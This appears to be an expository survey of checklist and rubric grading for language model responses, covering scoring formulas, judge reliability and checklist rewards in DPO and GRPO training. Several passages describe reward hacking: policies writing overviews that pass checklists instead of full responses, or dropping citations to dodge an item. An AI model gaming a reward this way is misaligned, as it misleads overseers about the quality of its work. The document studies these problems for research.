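# Checklists for grading language model responses: universal reasoning steps, task-specific criteria and their value as a reward

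## What a grading checklist is and what it replaces

A grading checklist is a list of criteria for grading a response from a language model, the kind of AI system that answers a written request (the prompt) with text. Each criterion is a small question, usually yes-or-no. A second language model or an ordinary computer program answers the questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Researchers first used these scores to compare models, and since 2025 they have also used them to train models.

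The lack of a grade matters most in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. Each response receives a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward is easy to compute for arithmetic or code, because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key or run the code against test cases. Most requests have no answer key. There are many good ways to write a condolence letter or explain why the sky is blue, so matching a response word for word against a reference answer would fail nearly every good one. Some explanations are still plainly better than others, and training needs a reward that reflects the difference.

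### Grades without an answer key

One source of that number is a reward model, a model that learns from people's preferences to output a reward directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the reward model adjusts its scores until the picks look probable. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

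P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters. Add 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt and every predicted preference stays where it was, so a reward model's raw number means nothing by itself.

The data also don't record why a person preferred an answer. Someone who picked the longer answer may have liked its content or merely its length, and the recorded choice is the same either way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models trained on such data tend to rely on response length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who made the comparisons, and that they need a great many comparisons.

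The other common source is a judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the response and grading instructions. In the simplest arrangement, it gives the whole response one mark, say from 1 to 10, called a holistic score. This requires no preference data, and anyone can change the grading standard by editing a sentence in the instructions. Gunjal and colleagues used this arrangement as a baseline in their training experiments, rescaling the mark to between 0 and 1 and using it as the reward.

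### What a 7 out of 10 leaves open

Suppose a judge gives 7 out of 10 to an explanation, written for a child, of why the sky is blue. The score doesn't show whether the physics was wrong, the explanation was too long, or it was too hard for the child. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) called overall scoring opaque for this reason.

It is also unclear how much the 7 depends on the response. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with the usual randomness of text generation switched on. Across repeats, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and others did so 40–50% of the time. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Each prompt came with a preferred response and a rejected one, and two of the judges gave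 the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. On the ten-point scale, the two responses tied in 23% to 48% of pairs, depending on the judge.

A score also depends on which model is judging. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that judges from the GPT-OSS family spread their marks over the 1–10 scale, while Qwen judges clustered theirs near 10. Judges also differ when marking essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran 12 judges over 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school examination, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), yet the average marks of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Replacing a judge with a newer version of the same model moved scores by as much as 133 points. Each total was the sum of separate marks for five competencies,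 so splitting a mark into parts does not by itself correct for a judge's harshness.

A judge's rankings are more stable than its marks. When *Judging What We Cannot Solve* reran its GPT-OSS judges with two other prompts, averaging 64 calls per answer, the scale of the marks changed but the rankings correlated above 0.9. Some of the noise can also be reduced without a checklist. Instead of using the single mark the judge writes, Girrbach and colleagues averaged all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. This removes the randomness and most of the ties. Together with a similar method based on the probability of "yes", it raised average accuracy at picking the better response by up to five percentage points. A checklist therefore has to do more than steady the marks to justify the extra work.

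### Items, verdicts and the formula

Each criterion on a checklist is called an item and is usually phrased so that "yes" means the response meets it. A universal item applies to every response, whatever the prompt, and may check for a step that any sound reasoning should contain. A task-specific item applies to one prompt or one kind of task. The answer to an item is called a verdict. It is usually yes or no, but it can also be a grade or "does not apply".

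A checklist for the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old, in under 150 words, why the sky is blue" might have six items, each weighted by how much it matters.

| Item | What a "yes" means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| U1 (universal) | The response answers the request without off-topic material | 2 |
| U2 (universal) | It makes only true claims | 2 |
| U3 (universal) | Each step follows from the last | 1 |
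| T1 (task-specific) | It is under 150 words | 1 |
| T2 (task-specific) | It says that air scatters blue light more than red | 3 |
| T3 (task-specific) | It uses words a ten-year-old knows | 1 |

A program can check T1 by counting words, but the other items need a judge. T1 is also atomic, meaning that it tests exactly one thing. U1 is less clearly atomic, because a response could answer the request and then drift off topic.

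The general formula for combining the verdicts is a weighted average:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here R is the reward, wₖ is the weight of item k, and sₖ is the judge's verdict on that item, which is 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a value in between if the judge gives partial credit. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty items does not outweigh a prompt with six. Gunjal and colleagues use this formula and point out that an answer key is the special case with a single item of weight 1, "Does the final answer match?"

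Some researchers also write items for faults, where "yes" means the response has the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which these items have negative weights, and a response that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of the weight. This is equivalent to rewording the item as "the response avoids misinformation", for example, and giving it a positive weight of the same size.

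The six weights above sum to 10. A response might be short, friendly and accurate, and tell the child that sunlight bounces around in the air, but never mention that blue light scatters more than red. It would fail only T2 and score 7/10. Another response might explain the scattering correctly, but run to 180 words and add that the sea gives the sky some of its colour. It would fail U2 and T1, and also score 7/10. Eight different combinations of failures on this list lead to this score.

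The checklist also produces a 7 out of 10, but this score comes from six separate verdicts. A teacher could look at them and object that the judge miscounted the words, or that T2 deserves a weight of 5, which nobody can do with a holistic 7. Splitting the grade into six verdicts doesn't make them more accurate than the single mark, because a judge that does not know why the sky is blue will get U2 wrong as readily as it would misjudge the whole response.

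### How a score trains a model

Researchers turn these scores into training in two main ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, works on preference pairs. For each prompt someone collects two responses and labels one chosen and the other rejected. With a checklist, the label goes by the higher R. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β·log[π(r)/π₀(r)] ),

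where c is the chosen response and r the rejected one, π is the probability that the policy assigns to a response, π₀ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how far the policy may drift from that copy. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most force on pairs that the policy currently has the wrong way round. No separate reward model is necessary. The loss contains only the order of the two responses, so a pair scoring 1.0 and 0.7 counts the same as a pair scoring 1.0 and 0.1.

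Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the sizes. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, called a rollout group: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Each response gets a reward, and then an advantage, which measures how far it stands above or below its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

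A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If four explanations of why the sky is blue score 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the two middle responses are the ones from the example above, their advantage of 0 makes neither more nor less likely, although one lacks the key fact and the other contains a falsehood.

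This arithmetic changes which faults of a holistic score matter. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward in the group, or halving them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. A judge that is equally harsh to every response therefore does no harm inside a rollout group, even though a 219-point gap would matter to a student. Ties do cause harm, because if every response in the group gets an 8, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A single item can fail in the same way. When all the responses pass it, the item is saturated, meaning it adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the comparison.

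Either method pushes the policy towards whatever raises R, including things nobody meant to reward. Raising the reward without improving what it was supposed to measure is called reward hacking, and a list of written criteria can be hacked in many ways.

### From a measure to a reward

Teachers used grading rubrics long before language models existed. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics for language models to educational measurement and adopt its levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of minimal yes-or-no questions.

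InFoBench was an early use of the atomic kind on language models. Qin and colleagues assembled 500 instructions and broke them into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with a customer number, and then a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, and if even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about length is "no". A model's score is the fraction of the benchmark's requirements that it meets. This is the formula for R with every weight equal to 1, except that it pools items across instructions, so an instruction with eight requirements counts for more than one with three.

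Qin and colleagues also tested whether the yes-or-no questions made graders agree more. Three experts graded responses from five models to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. For each pair of models, the researchers checked whether the experts agreed on which had done better, or on a tie. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.284 with the overall marks and 0.532 with the questions.

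This large gap is a good reason to take decomposition seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts always answered the questions after they had read and marked the responses once, so some of the extra agreement may come from the second reading. Graders can also agree and all be wrong. And these graders were people, whereas the judge in later work is nearly always a language model.

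*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, still uses the same ratio, multiplied by 100. In between, there were changes in who wrote the questions and what the score was used for. Experts wrote InFoBench's questions by hand. Later in 2024 came CheckEval and TICK, two evaluation methods built on yes-or-no questions, and in TICK a language model writes the list for each instruction. In 2025 the lists became rewards. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used them to pick preference pairs for DPO, in a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), and Gunjal and colleagues used them with GRPO.

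Papers use the terms "rubric" and "checklist" inconsistently. Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as "checklist-style supervision", while the RLCF work calls much the same thing a checklist. Unlike a checklist, which has only yes-or-no items, a rubric may have graded levels, but many papers on "rubrics" use only binary items. "Checklist" can refer to both, with "rubric" kept for titles and quotations.

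Researchers were already using written criteria in training before 2025. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite Constitutional AI in 2022, which trained a model on feedback from a fixed set of principles, and Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which used written rules as direct rewards for safe behaviour. They treat lists that depend on the prompt as a separate category, and arrange the field by how much the criteria depend on the prompt, from principles fixed in advance to lists for a single prompt.

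## Deciding what to ask of every response and what to ask of one task

The checklist for explaining why the sky is blue had three items that would suit almost any prompt and three that suit only that one. A list made only of universal items can't be used to check whether the response says that air scatters blue light more than red, which is the fact the child asked about. If all the items are task-specific, the writer of each list has to remember to ask whether the response is true and on topic.

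### Three meanings of "universal"

The universal items in the sky checklist were conditions on the final answer, but people also use "universal" for steps in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. Sound reasoning on nearly any task involves understanding the request, keeping track of its constraints, drawing valid inferences and verifying the result, so a designer might check every trace for those steps. A procedure for the judge, such as settling factual errors before considering style, can also be universal if the judge follows it on every case.

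The same words can serve all three purposes. For example, "Check that the answer meets every constraint in the request" can be applied to the 150-word limit in the sky prompt. As an item on the final answer, it passes any response of 140 words, whether or not the model counted them. As a step in the trace, it passes a model that counts its words but miscounts and writes 180, and it fails a model that writes 140 without counting. As an instruction to the judge, it only affects how carefully the judge counts, so a response can't pass or fail it.

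Each use needs its own evidence. A checklist item needs evidence that responses that pass it are better than responses that fail it, across the tasks where it will apply. A reasoning step needs evidence that traces containing it reach correct answers more often and that the step contributes to this, since a model can write "let me verify this" without verifying anything. Designers can test a judging procedure by running the same judge with and without it on cases where the right verdict is known. Listing the constraints first may make a judge more accurate, but that doesn't show that readers want such a list in the answer.

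### Four places to put the fixed part

Most systems keep some parts of the checklist the same for all tasks and vary the rest. They differ in which parts they fix and in what the judge returns.

| Layout | The same for every task | Specific to the task or its category | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended item | One item on every list | All the other items | A score for each item |
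| Shared template | Instructions for writing items, and an overall mark | The items, and extra guidance for the task type | A verdict on each item and a mark for the whole response |
| Coarse list with fine items | The rules for adding fine items | A list for the task category, and up to two items for the task | One verdict on the whole attempt |
| Audit categories | Rules for writing items, and categories for finding gaps | The items | A verdict on each item |

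*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* appended this item because, in initial experiments, models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview could still score well. For example, if the checklist for a short story requires a lighthouse keeper, a storm and a reconciliation, a summary of the story would mention all three.

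The RLCF researchers therefore put one "universal requirement" on every list, with an importance weight of 100 out of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. In 2023, Sun and colleagues had responded to a similar problem in reward models that take written instructions by adding three hand-picked instructions in every case.

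This requirement breaks the researchers' own rule that items should be atomic, because it puts directness and tone into a single question. A reply to a legal query that is direct but far too chatty gets one score for both, so the score doesn't show which one failed. The requirement has a weight of 100, but its share of the reward shrinks as the list gets longer. With four other items weighted 75 each, it makes up 100/400, or 25%, of the reward. With nine such items, it makes up 100/775, or about 13%.

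Another option is to keep every item task-specific and standardise the instructions for writing them. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use a small model to sort prompts into six types: exact reasoning, explanation, transformation of a given text, decision support, creative writing, and a general type for unclear cases. GPT-5 then writes the items, following a template shared by all prompts and extra guidance for the prompt's type. In the template, they ask for items that a judge can answer separately with yes, partly or no, and that distinguish between responses even when all are broadly acceptable. They discourage items such as "uses the right language", which almost any reasonable response passes, and tell GPT-5 not to force in safety items where the prompt poses no risk.

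The plug-ins show how few items suit every prompt. For exact reasoning, a correct final answer should be among the most heavily weighted items, and the checklist should include no style items. Creative writing has no standard answer to check, and at least half of the items should cover how events connect and develop rather than whether some element appears. Invention is welcome in a story, but checklists for summaries and translations should avoid rewarding it. The plug-in for exact reasoning also comes close to a set of universal reasoning steps. Its items cover whether intermediate conclusions support the answer and whether later steps use earlier ones correctly, and it includes a warning against rewarding a response for writing many steps.

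The judge grades what is expected of every response with a separate overall mark from 0 to 10, which it gives without looking at the checklist items. Weng and colleagues tested the combination on RewardBench v2, a benchmark that measures how well a scorer ranks better responses above worse ones. The items alone scored 77.0, the overall mark alone 80.0, and the average of the two 84.7. Adding programs that check constraints such as length raised this to 85.1. The items alone trailed the overall mark most on factual accuracy (69.4 against 76.8), precise instructions (54.4 against 61.8) and safety (84.1 against 90.5). One plausible reason is that the item writer sees only the prompt and can't foresee which false claim a response will make.

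Part of the gain from combining them may come from averaging two noisy scores, which reduces noise and breaks ties whatever the scores measure. The fixed part also made the system less dependent on good lists. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open-weight model to write the list items, the score fell by 2.0 points with the lists alone but by only 0.6 with the full reward.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, use some criteria for a whole category of tasks and others for a single task. Their judge decides from screenshots whether an agent operating a phone or computer through its screen has succeeded. The method assigns each instruction to one of eight task families, such as deleting something, sending a message or answering a question from the screen, with a general family as the fallback. Each family has a fixed list of coarse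 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these lists from 232 recorded attempts, 90 of them successful, and revised them where judgements based on them disagreed with the actual outcomes.

A model then reads the instruction and adds zero, one or two fine items. Each must be based on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction. These limits exist because a model told to write criteria tends to write some, including requirements the user never stated.

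Xiong and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured F1, which combines the share of approved attempts that had succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge approved. With one of their judge models, F1 was 80.7 without either part, 84.6 with either one alone, and 86.6 with both. Either part alone raised F1 by 3.9 points and adding the other raised it by only 2.0 more, so their benefits overlap a good deal. Neither part alone beat ZeroGUI, an older method that uses one fixed template for all tasks and takes a majority of four votes, which scored 84.8 with the same judge model and number of screenshots.

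Fine items check details that a coarse list leaves out, such as where text is placed. In one case, the user wanted "Hello, World!" at the top of a note, and the agent put it below the existing sentence. With only the coarse list, the judge approved the attempt because the text was in the note. With only the fine items, which specified the placement, it misread the order of the lines and approved the attempt again. It rejected the attempt only when it had both. It is hard to know how much this case shows, since the second error was a visual misreading, and the judge might have rejected the attempt on a rerun with only the fine items.

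These coarse lists also mix conditions on the result with verification steps for the judge, common pitfalls, and rules such as requiring a format only if the instruction states it, so they aren't strictly checklists. The judge reads all of this and returns a single verdict, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the conditions from the benefit of the guidance on how to judge.

Fixed categories can also be kept out of the scoring. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, grade the execution logs of agents on long tasks. People write the rules for a valid item once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies them to each task's instruction and official tests to produce a list of 4 to 15 items. The researchers use five categories (comprehension, acquisition, computation, construction and validation) to look for types of requirement that a list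 leaves out and to diagnose where an agent failed, but not to write the items.

The five names sort the requirements of a task, although they sound like steps in reasoning. Qin, Yin and Wang found that the scheme covered 99.4% of the requirements they tested it on. Coverage fell to 79.6% when some of the definitions were removed, and to zero when unrelated definitions were used. It stayed at 98.7% when the names were swapped but the definitions were kept, so the names hardly mattered. The scheme also covered 355 of 357 stated requirements on 20 unseen tasks. This is good evidence that the categories are broad enough for an audit, but not that an agent does better work by going through five such stages. Rewarding reasoning traces for showing those stages would require evidence that they improve the work.

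The same researchers also tried a purely universal list, which used the same five questions for every task. They measured how often a run that passed the official tests outscored one that failed, where guessing gives 0.5. The universal questions scored 0.613 and the task-specific items 0.689. When people compared two attempts at the same task, their preference matched the universal questions 57% of the time and the task-specific items 73%.

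Those results favour task-specific items, but the model that wrote the items had seen the official tests, which determine whether a run passes. TICK also writes a list for each task, without any link to the tests, and it was no better than the fixed questions at separating passes from failures (0.598, or 0.610 after a change of wording to suit agents). It matched people's preferences better than the fixed questions did, at 69%. The methods covered slightly different sets of runs, so small gaps mean little. It seems that fitting the items to the task was enough to get closer to human judgement, but that predicting the official result also required some knowledge of the tests.

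### Learning universal items from preferences

In all these layouts, the fixed part reflects somebody's view of what every response needs. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Auto-Rubric, a method that learns the fixed part from preference pairs instead. A language model reads a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, and proposes criteria that would explain the preference. A judge then applies the criteria to the two responses without seeing the label. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model receives feedback and revises the criteria, up to ten times.

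On pairs of responses labelled by people, the criteria identified the right response 86.1% of the time at first and 95.8% by the end. This test is lenient because the criteria are tested on the same pair they came from. A rule that the recipe must mention "sweet soy sauce" could pass the test and be useless for any other prompt.

The criteria from different pairs go into a pool, which soon fills up with near-duplicates. To choose among them, Xie and colleagues turn each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions, and compute the coding rate of a set of n criteria:

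C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²n) )

The columns of E are the vectors, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The determinant grows with the volume that the vectors span, so C is higher for a set whose vectors point in many directions. If every vector has length 1 and the logarithm is natural, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves C at 0.80, but adding a criterion at right angles to the first instead raises it to 1.10. The algorithm keeps adding the criterion that raises C the most, and stops when new batches of pairs bring almost no gain. That happened after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria selected.

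A language model then organised the 60 into five dimensions, each with several concrete checks. The number five was a setting that the researchers chose in advance, so it is no discovery about human preferences. They measured how each dimension did by itself and how much accuracy fell when they removed it from the full list:

| Dimension | Pairs where it favours one response | Correct when it does | Accuracy lost without it |
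|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 points |
| Compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 points |
| Clarity and structure | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 points |
| Comprehensive, coherent coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 points |
| Fidelity to narrative and context | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 points |

No dimension alone is a strong guide to which response was preferred, given that a coin toss is right half the time. The dimension that applies least often is the most reliable when it does apply. Removing clarity hurts performance most, even more than removing factual accuracy. This probably reflects the preferences of the people or models who chose between the responses, and it doesn't mean that clarity matters more to readers than truth.

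The source of the labels affects the list in other ways. A second list, learned from pairs that GPT-4 had scored, has four broadly similar dimensions, but its fifth is ethical responsibility instead of narrative fidelity. It also includes the check "make assumptions and intermediate steps explicit", which is a reasoning step rather than a condition on the answer. That check makes sense for a derivation but not for a condolence letter.

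To see which parts of the method mattered, Xie and colleagues replaced them one at a time, using Qwen3-32B as the judge on two benchmarks of response pairs and sets:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Full method | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| Criteria written once, without revision | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Revision without checking against the label | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Random selection instead of coding rate | 79.1 | 86.8 |
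| Flat list instead of five dimensions | 81.1 | 87.4 |

On RewardBench 2, checking against the label scored only 0.3 points higher than blind revision, about as much as results vary when the whole method is rerun. On RM-Bench the gain was 2.3 points, well above that variation. Selection by coding rate helped on both benchmarks, but random selection from the pool gave more than half of the improvement on RewardBench 2. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge any sensible general criteria. A hand-written grading prompt from another benchmark, Arena-Hard, beat the learned list by a point on RewardBench 2, but scored only 71.4 on JudgeBench, against 80.9 for the list.

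In these experiments the judge read the whole list and then ranked the responses, without giving a separate verdict on each item. The scores therefore support using the learned list to guide a judge, but the experiments did not test whether adding up separate verdicts on the same items would produce a better score.

### Procedures written for the judge

If a universal list is mainly used to guide a judge, it can take another form. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Rubrics* that criteria applied separately and unconditionally leave out much of what a judge needs to know. Such criteria are poorly suited to explaining what to settle first, what to do only for certain kinds of query, how to compare two responses directly, or how to handle a tie. Their method, Eval-Skill, instead gives the judge one document per domain, containing a workflow and usually some principles for particular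 conditions.

To write the document, a strong model studies how the judge handles 100 labelled cases and drafts five different workflows. The researchers keep the two that make the judge most accurate on those cases and merge them to get a third. They then add principles to each of the three and keep whichever version does best, with or without principles. They compare workflows this way because workflows are harder to merge than principles, since there is no obvious way to combine two that begin with different questions.

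On held-out cases from RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B picked the right response 57.0% of the time unaided. Its accuracy fell to 50.6% when it first wrote a checklist for the query and then judged by it. Checklists from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only brought accuracy back to 57.0%, while the Eval-Skill document raised it to 70.5%. Yue and colleagues had a model classify the failures under self-written checklists, and it attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. They attribute these failures to writing the checklist from the query alone, without seeing how the responses differ.

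The comparison favours the workflows, which drew on 100 labelled cases from the same domain of the same benchmark, while the checklists drew on none. The judge also only read each checklist before choosing a winner, so the drop to 50.6% is weak evidence about checklists whose items get separate verdicts. The comparison is still the right kind of evidence for the workflow as a judging procedure, because the same judge was right more often with it on the same cases. But these results give no reason to want the workflow to appear in a response or a reasoning trace.

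### Choosing what to fix

Universal items catch faults that the writer of a task-specific list didn't foresee. The RLCF requirement, for example, was meant to catch overviews. But an item general enough to fit every prompt is often saturated, meaning that almost every decent response passes it.

The pass rate is a poor guide to which items to delete. An item that every response passes is still worth keeping if training would push responses towards failing it once it was gone. If the RLCF requirement works, the policy stops writing overviews and every response passes, but removing the requirement then would let overviews raise the reward again. A grammar item can be removed without this effect if the model makes no grammar errors and gains nothing by making them. Weng and colleagues keep basic requirements of this kind, but limit their number and don't let them take up all the high weights.

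Comparability across tasks matters a great deal when scores are used to show that a model has improved since last month, or that it is better at stories than at summaries. DPO and GRPO don't need it, since they only compare responses to the same prompt. Fixed items make scores more comparable because their wording is the same for every task, but their difficulty still varies. For example, "It makes only true claims" is much easier to satisfy in a poem than in tax advice. Sorting task-specific items into fixed categories is a compromise that allows statements such as "most failures were in validation" without asking the same questions of every task.

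Some universal items don't apply to every prompt. For example, "Every quotation matches the source" can't be tested when the user supplied no source. If the judge answers yes by default, it inflates the score. With two such items out of six, a response that meets half of the other four gets 4/6, or 67%, instead of 50%. If the judge answers no, the response loses credit for a fault it couldn't have had. The checklist therefore needs either a "does not apply" verdict that removes the item from both the sum and the total weight, or a way to leave the item out beforehand, such as sorting prompts by type.

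It is safer to decide whether a checklist item applies by looking at the prompt, before any response exists. Suppose an item requires every citation to support its claim, and the judge drops the item whenever a response has no citations. A policy in training can then avoid failing the item by citing nothing. If the prompt calls for sources, the item applies, and a response without any should fail it.

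"Does not apply" is also different from "cannot tell". The judge that Qin, Yin and Wang used may abstain when the log lacks the evidence to decide an item, and the item is then left out of the score. When they counted every abstention as a no instead, the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs grew from 0.338 to 0.445. They kept the original rule anyway because they reasoned that missing evidence is not evidence of failure. Under that rule, the scores can fail to separate successful runs from unsuccessful ones when evidence is scarce. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items, and in 58 of 74 pairs the successful and the unsuccessful run got the same score.

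## Writing the items for a particular task

The training set for RLCF needed lists for 130,000 prompts, far too many for people to write, so a language model wrote the items, as in most later work. The methods differ mainly in what the model is given as input. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) reimplements ten published methods in one software library and sorts them into five classes. Two classes, direct and contrastive, produce a list for each prompt. The other three (deductive, inductive and interactive) produce one list for a whole kind of task, such as summarising news articles.

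### Where the items come from

In direct writing, a model reads only the prompt and returns yes-or-no questions, as in TICK. The usual fault is that the questions just restate the prompt. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, the question "Does the response explain why the sky is blue?" is faithful to it, but the judge still has to work out what a correct explanation would be.

The writer can also pick out the facts or steps in a reference answer and turn them into items. Zhou and Tan treat the reference answer as an optional input to direct writing, not as a separate class. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects answers from four strong models and extracts "key points", the pieces of knowledge that a full answer should contain. Extraction tends to carry over incidental details of the reference. If the reference compares air molecules to pebbles in a pond, the list may include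 an item about pebbles. Any mistake in the reference also becomes a requirement.

Contrastive writing starts from responses of different quality. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, four small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads their answers, writes a checklist of the ways a response could fail, and rates each item's importance from 0 to 100. The researchers call this candidate-based writing.

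Zhang and colleagues use another contrastive method, which compares a better response from a strong model with a worse one from the policy. The checklist writer first turns the prompt's explicit constraints into items, then adds items for content that only the strong model's response has, notes what the two responses share, and finally splits any broad criteria.

Liu and Wang (2026) object in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that a writer who looks for differences between sampled responses can overlook a requirement that all of them meet or all of them miss. Responses can also differ in ways that don't matter. If the better explanation of the sky happens to use bullet points, the writer may add an item for bullet points.

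The deductive approach to writing a checklist for a whole kind of task, used by CheckEval, starts with dimensions chosen by experts, such as coherence and fluency for summaries, and a model breaks each one down into questions. The list can't cover anything the experts left out, and a vague dimension easily turns into several questions with the same meaning. The inductive approach starts with reviewers' comments. A model rewrites them as general questions, merges the duplicates, filters the rest and selects a final set. Reviewers mostly comment on what annoyed them, so they may never mention a requirement that every past response met. Interactive methods combine the two approaches by starting from dimensions and adding remarks that people and models make while thinking aloud as they evaluate.

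Zhou and Tan tried four of the classes on authors' replies to peer reviews, using 100 review–reply pairs from a 2019 machine learning conference. For the inductive list, the writer read 1,000 reviewer sentences about weaknesses in papers. With every class, the share of items that a reply passed correlated only weakly with the reviewer's rating (0.19 to 0.27). Only the two shared lists, deductive and inductive, significantly predicted whether the reviewer would change the rating. They scored 0.668 and 0.630 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.587 for direct lists and 0.531 for contrastive ones. The sample is small, but shared lists ought to do well here because replies to reviewers all do much the same job.

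### Does it help to see responses first?

The RLCF researchers compared direct and candidate-based writing on prompts from InFoBench. They rated the lists for 50 of the easier prompts by hand, and GPT-4o rated the lists for all 500.

| Measure | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, GPT-4o | Candidate-based, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
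| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better list | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The candidate-based lists did better overall in both evaluations. People rated them more comprehensive than the other lists, while GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive. For atomicity, people found a gap of 22 points, but GPT-4o rated nearly everything atomic. The two evaluations used different sets of prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4o may also be bad at noticing compound items, in which case a model is a poor choice for checking a list for them.

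The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of list. FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate, the share of responses that meet every constraint in the prompt, was 71.4% before training, 72.8% with direct lists and 75.3% with candidate-based lists. On InFoBench the two kinds of list did about equally well (84.3 and 84.1, up from 78.1), perhaps because InFoBench's questions restate the instruction piece by piece, much as direct lists do. On IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check, the average of the four reported scores fell from 77.3 to 75.8 with direct lists and rose to 78.6 with candidate-based lists. The researchers saw moderate variation between their models on IFEval, so these differences could partly be noise.

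The advantage did not appear when Zhou and Tan tested both approaches without training. On 100 pairs of responses, direct lists gave the preferred response the higher score 75 times and contrastive lists 70 times, a difference too small to favour either approach. They used GPT-5-mini to write the lists. It is a newer model than the one used in RLCF and may have benefited less from seeing bad answers.

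Liu and Wang argue for writing items without looking at responses. Before writing a list, their writer model reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are explicit and how binding they are, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could fail while looking relevant. They compared its lists with lists that experts had written from the instruction alone. On instruction-following prompts, F1 (which here combines the share of expert items matched with the share of generated items that match one) was 46.3, against 34.9 for the better of two writers trained on contrasts between responses. On chat prompts it was 32.1 against 23.6. The comparison favours this approach because the experts hadn't seen any responses either, and the writers also differed in their teacher models and training. Even the best writer matched fewer than a third of the experts' items on chat prompts.

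### Five tests for an item

However the writer gets its items, each one should pass five tests. The examples are for the sky prompt.

| Test | Bad item | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Is it under 150 words and easy for a ten-year-old? | Make the length and the vocabulary separate items |
| Checkable | Is the physics explained properly? | Does it say that air scatters blue light more than red? |
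| Required by the prompt | Does it name the physicist Lord Rayleigh? | Delete it |
| Able to separate responses | Does it mention light? | Does it explain why blue light reaches us from all over the sky? |
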